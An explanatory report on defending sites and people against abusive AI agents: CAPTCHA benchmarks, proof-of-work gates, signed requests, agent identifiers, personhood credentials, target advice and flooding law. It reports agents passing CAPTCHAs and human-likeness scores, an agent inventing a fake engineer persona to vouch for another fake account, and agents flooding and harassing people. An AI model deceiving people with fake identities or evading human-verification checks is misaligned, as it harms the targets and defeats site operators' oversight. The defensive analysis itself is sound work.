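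These figures assume that every request needs a new solution. In practice, a browser that solves the puzzle gets a pass that stays valid for a while, so that readers don't have to wait at every click. The site should therefore also limit how many requests each pass allows.

The gate also causes problems for legitimate visitors. An old phone that is ten times slower than a laptop would take five seconds, and people who block JavaScript, the language in which web pages run programs, may not get in. The Free Software Foundation, which has had its own trouble with crawlers, declined to use Anubis in 2025 because it objected to making visitors' computers do useless calculations, which it compared to malware. *Anubis*, the program's own description, calls it "a bit of a nuclear response" and warns that some search engines will probably stop listing the site. The notice to visitors calls it a compromise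 and a placeholder until its developers get better at recognising automated browsers. That seems fair, since the gate suits a volunteer-run site that crawlers are knocking offline better than a shop that needs customers to find it.

### Limits on new accounts

Phone verifications are too cheap in many countries to keep out a small group of fake accounts, so a platform may also ask for a payment or an identity document. Stricter checks stop more fake accounts, but they also exclude people who have no documents or have good reason to stay anonymous.

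Limits on what new accounts can do are harder to defeat by buying more accounts. Suppose 100 new accounts each send the potter ten messages a day, or 1,000 in total. If the platform lets a new account send a stranger only one message until she replies, she receives 100. If it also limits her main inbox to five messages a day from new accounts, she sees only five there, however many accounts the agent has. The rest can go into a separate folder, though a genuine new customer's message may end up there too.

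A platform can also look for accounts that act together, such as those that were created on the same day, are active at the same hours or mostly support one another. In AISI's test, an agent invented an engineer, Lena Brandt, whose new account vouched for another new account. A platform could show readers that both accounts are new without deciding whether either is fake.

False alarms limit how much a platform can rely on such signs. Suppose 10,000 of its million accounts are fake, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine ones. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 genuine ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts belong to real people. Genuine groups can also look coordinated, as the potter's customers would if they all defended her on the same evening. Slowing down flagged accounts or asking them for more proof is therefore better than deleting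 them automatically.

### Do CAPTCHAs still separate people from agents?

A *CAPTCHA* is a test designed to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as selecting every picture that contains a bus. Capable agents now pass many of them. In May 2025, the best agents still scored 53.3 percentage points below people on *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a collection of 20 puzzle types. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that by February 2026, leading models solved one traditional type every time and a harder logic puzzle 80% to 90% of the time.

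Liu and colleagues then designed 27 new types of puzzle that require things agents do badly, such as following movement or remembering something that is no longer on the screen. People solved nearly all of these puzzles, while the leading agents solved fewer than one in ten. But the researchers had first tested the puzzles on a model and kept types that remained difficult for agents. The gap therefore shows what those agents couldn't do at the time, and is a poor guide to how long the puzzles will stay difficult.

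Agents do worse on CAPTCHAs that also check how they reach the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. In one version, a correct answer counted only if the clicks and drags that led to it also looked right.

| Version of the test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Cluttered page | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
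| Harder puzzles (five types) | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Clicks and drags also checked (eight types) | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

Opus had scored 88.0% on the same eight types without the extra check. The checks were rules written for the benchmark, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that these rules don't cover everything real websites use.

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with 150 runs by three agents on 30 short tasks. On the two CAPTCHA tasks, people and agents scored about the same but clicked in noticeably different patterns. On the 13 tasks where scores matched, a detector that used behaviour would rank a random person as more human than a random agent 88% of the time. A detector that used only scores would do so 55% of the time, little better than chance. Three of the four researchers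 work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in this result. The difference between people and agents shrank when a model had learned from human choices. One such model passed as human in 44% of its runs on three of the tasks, compared with at most 20% for ordinary agents.

*Broken Gates* (2026) found less encouraging results for a check that is common on real websites, which sets no puzzle and instead gives each visitor a score from 0 to 1 for how human they seem. In a setting that the researchers had prepared, every login that an agent completed scored at least 0.9, whichever model the agent ran on. The choice of model affected only whether the agent finished the login. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, which tested different systems under different conditions, but it shows that a detector can work well in a laboratory while a widely used product fails.

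A CAPTCHA still stops simple scripts and weaker agents, but passing one is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human. It can also slow down a capable agent if the site limits attempts. An agent that passes 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average, while one that passes 90% of the time usually needs only one. Harder puzzles shut out more people, particularly those with poor sight or limited use of their hands. A CAPTCHA also can't stop one person from opening a hundred accounts by solving a hundred puzzles.

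### Signed requests and identifiers for agents

Websites could ask agents to identify themselves instead of trying to detect them. Today a bot usually identifies itself by including a name in its requests or by using a published list of internet addresses. Any other program can copy the name, and the list can be misleading when companies rent their machines.

*Web Bot Auth* is a proposal to replace these with a digital signature. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. It can then apply a rate limit to all requests signed under that address, even if they come from many machines.

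Signed requests would have helped the Wikimedia Foundation, which took almost five months to publicly link a flood of requests to OpenAI's agents, but only if the agents had signed those requests, including any made by scripts they wrote. The surest way to do this is to have a proxy outside the agent add the signatures. Signatures would also have been of limited use against the flaw that let strangers send traffic through OpenAI's crawler, because they would have identified OpenAI but not the person who sent the links.

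The current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is a draft dated 1 September 2026 and isn't yet a standard. It comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The draft states that a valid signature doesn't reveal who runs an agent or whether it is harmless, that signing is optional, and that an operator can abandon one address and start again with another. Most requests have no signature, so a missing one isn't evidence that the sender is a bot or has something to hide.

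A signature can reduce privacy by making it easier to link an agent's visits to different sites, so Meunier and Major recommend in the draft that a key represent a company or a service rather than a person. That is hard to do for an assistant that works for only one owner. If the large networks let in only signed traffic from companies they know, they might also shut out newcomers, such as an independent researcher's crawler or a new search engine.

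*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifying the agent itself, in contrast to a signature, which identifies where a request came from. Each running instance of an AI system would have an identifier linked to information about it, so someone investigating an incident could find out whom to contact or who can shut the system down. No general system of this kind appears to be in use. The privacy risk depends on who can look up the owner. A public register would expose people who use agents for private matters, but if looking up an owner required a court order, the register would be little help to someone whose website is down now.

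The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on agent identity. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began on 17 February 2026, supports industry-led standards, openly developed protocols, and research on agent security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the same month, drew more than 600 responses. NIST followed it with ten principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards don't yet meet all ten principles,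 and it hasn't yet published its practical guide. The work is aimed mainly at organisations that want to deploy agents safely, so it will do little to restrain an owner who doesn't.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A *personhood credential* identifies people instead of agents. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe a digital credential that someone could get from a government or another trusted issuer after showing that they are a real person who doesn't already have one. They could then prove to a website that they hold the credential without giving their name. Cryptography would give each person one fixed pseudonym per site, different from their pseudonyms on other sites. A site could therefore recognise a second account from the same person, but sites couldn't track that person by comparing records.

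This addresses the Sybil problem, because twenty fabricated accounts would need twenty people's credentials. However, a credential doesn't show who is typing, so an owner could give theirs to an agent, which could then run one account. Some people would probably sell or lend their credentials, as sellers already do with phone verifications. A person might also get credentials from several issuers.

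No system of this kind is in general use on the web. The best-known attempt, World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, identifies people by scanning their irises. Regulators in several countries have ordered it to stop collecting scans. Adler and colleagues note that a credential needn't involve biometrics, but every method leaves somebody out. Requiring official documents, for example, excludes people who have none. An issuer that can refuse or withdraw a credential can also keep a person off every site that demands one.

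| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Working-group draft | Which published key signed a request | Who runs the agent, and why |
| Identifiers for AI systems | Research proposal | Which agent acted and whom to contact | Who may look up the owner |
| NIST's initiative | Principles published, guide to come | How an organisation should identify its agents | Agents outside such organisations |
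| Personhood credentials | Proposal, with some disputed services | That an account has a distinct person behind it | Whether that person is the one typing |

A hostile owner can ignore all four systems. Their agent can leave its requests unsigned and avoid sites that ask for credentials. The systems constrain such an owner only if sites refuse or restrict everyone who doesn't take part, including ordinary people who can't or won't. A reasonable compromise is to leave reading open to all and ask for proof only before actions that can hurt someone, such as messaging many strangers or posting reviews.

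### What a target can do

Someone whose inbox is suddenly flooded should first check their bank and card accounts directly, because the flood may be meant to hide a warning. They can then sort messages from known contacts into a separate folder. The woman in the earlier example receives 1,000 emails a day, 40 of them genuine. If 30 of those come from people in her address book, she can read their subject lines in 90 seconds and search the remaining 970 emails for specific names or order numbers. This is safer than deleting everything from strangers, which would lose the other ten genuine emails.

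Arguing with an agent that is posting abuse gives it more material to respond to. One clear message telling it to stop is still worthwhile, because agents sometimes obey and an owner who reads the message can no longer claim not to know about the abuse.

The owner of a flooded website should contact the hosting company, which can block IP addresses, move the site behind a content delivery network, and check whether other sites on the same server are also affected. Cloudflare's free service includes basic flood protection, and Cloudflare and Google protect some news and human rights sites for free.

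The target should collect evidence early, since platforms remove accounts and hosts delete old logs. Useful records include:

- server logs with the time, address and page of each request
- original emails, with the hidden routing information that a screenshot leaves out
- dated copies of posts and account profiles
- bills, lost orders and hours spent on repairs

Targets can report abuse to the platform, the company whose network the traffic came from and, if they know which model was involved, the model's provider. In the United States, the FBI takes reports of internet crime online, and the UK has a national reporting service for fraud and cybercrime.

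Official guidance on agent incidents offers targets little help so far. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so the target of a private owner's agent can't count on being notified. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

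### Tracing an agent to its owner

A target can normally trace an internet address to a hosting company or internet provider, and an account name to a platform. These companies may know who pays for the service, but they generally disclose it only to the police or under a court order. In the United States, a target can sue an unnamed person and then ask the court to make the company identify that person. English courts can order a company that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose who was responsible. Both routes take time and usually require a lawyer, and they are harder if the company is in another country.

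The model's provider may have records of what the owner asked for, but someone first has to identify the provider. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh switched between several providers, and came forward anonymously before anyone had traced the owner. If the model ran on the owner's computer, no provider has any records. Even a successful trace may identify only the person who pays for the account. The messages between the owner and the agent would be better evidence of what the owner wanted.

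### What the law says about flooding a site

Deliberately flooding a website is a crime in the United States and the UK. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending a program, information, code or command. "Damage" includes making a system less available, so a flood can count even if nobody breaks in. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to ten if it causes certain serious harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year. To sue under the Act, a target usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 too, which a small shop might not reach even after a week offline.

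In the UK, section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who does something they know is unauthorised, either intending to impair a computer's operation or being reckless about whether they will. Temporary impairment counts. So does causing an act to be done, which seems broad enough to include instructing an agent. The maximum sentence is ten years.

Both laws can also apply to message flooding. In the British case *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail system consents to receiving ordinary email but not to email sent to disrupt it. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a US appeals court allowed a company to sue over a flood of calls and emails as intentional damage. It rejected the claim of unauthorised access because the company's phones and mailboxes were open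 to the public. These laws are a poor fit for a few hundred messages that overwhelm a person but not a server. Harassment law may be more useful there, and defamation law may apply to false accusations.

The law is much less clear if an agent floods a site that nobody told it to flood. Neither country treats software as a defendant, so a prosecutor has to prove what a person intended or knew. The US offence requires intentional damage. Related offences cover reckless and accidental damage, but only when it follows intentional unauthorised access, and requesting public pages generally isn't unauthorised. An American owner whose agent gets stuck in a retry loop has therefore probably not committed this federal crime.

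British prosecutors can also bring a case based on recklessness. They would have to show that the agent's owner knew of the risk and unreasonably took it, and knew that the requests were unauthorised. This would be hard to prove about someone who had left an ordinary page-watching script running overnight. It would be easier if the website's owner had complained and the agent's owner had read the complaint and done nothing. No court in either country appears to have decided such a case.

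The October guidance defines an action as "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action resulting from prompt injection therefore counts as instructed. The definition is meant to help organisations classify incidents, and it doesn't determine who is legally responsible. For example, an owner may be blameless for an instructed action if an outsider planted the instruction. An owner who ignored repeated warnings may be at fault even though the action was uninstructed.

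Civil courts can hold an agent's owner liable for carelessness without proof of intent. Since January 2026, California has also barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The target must still show that the owner's carelessness caused the harm, which will be difficult if nobody recorded what the agent was told to do.
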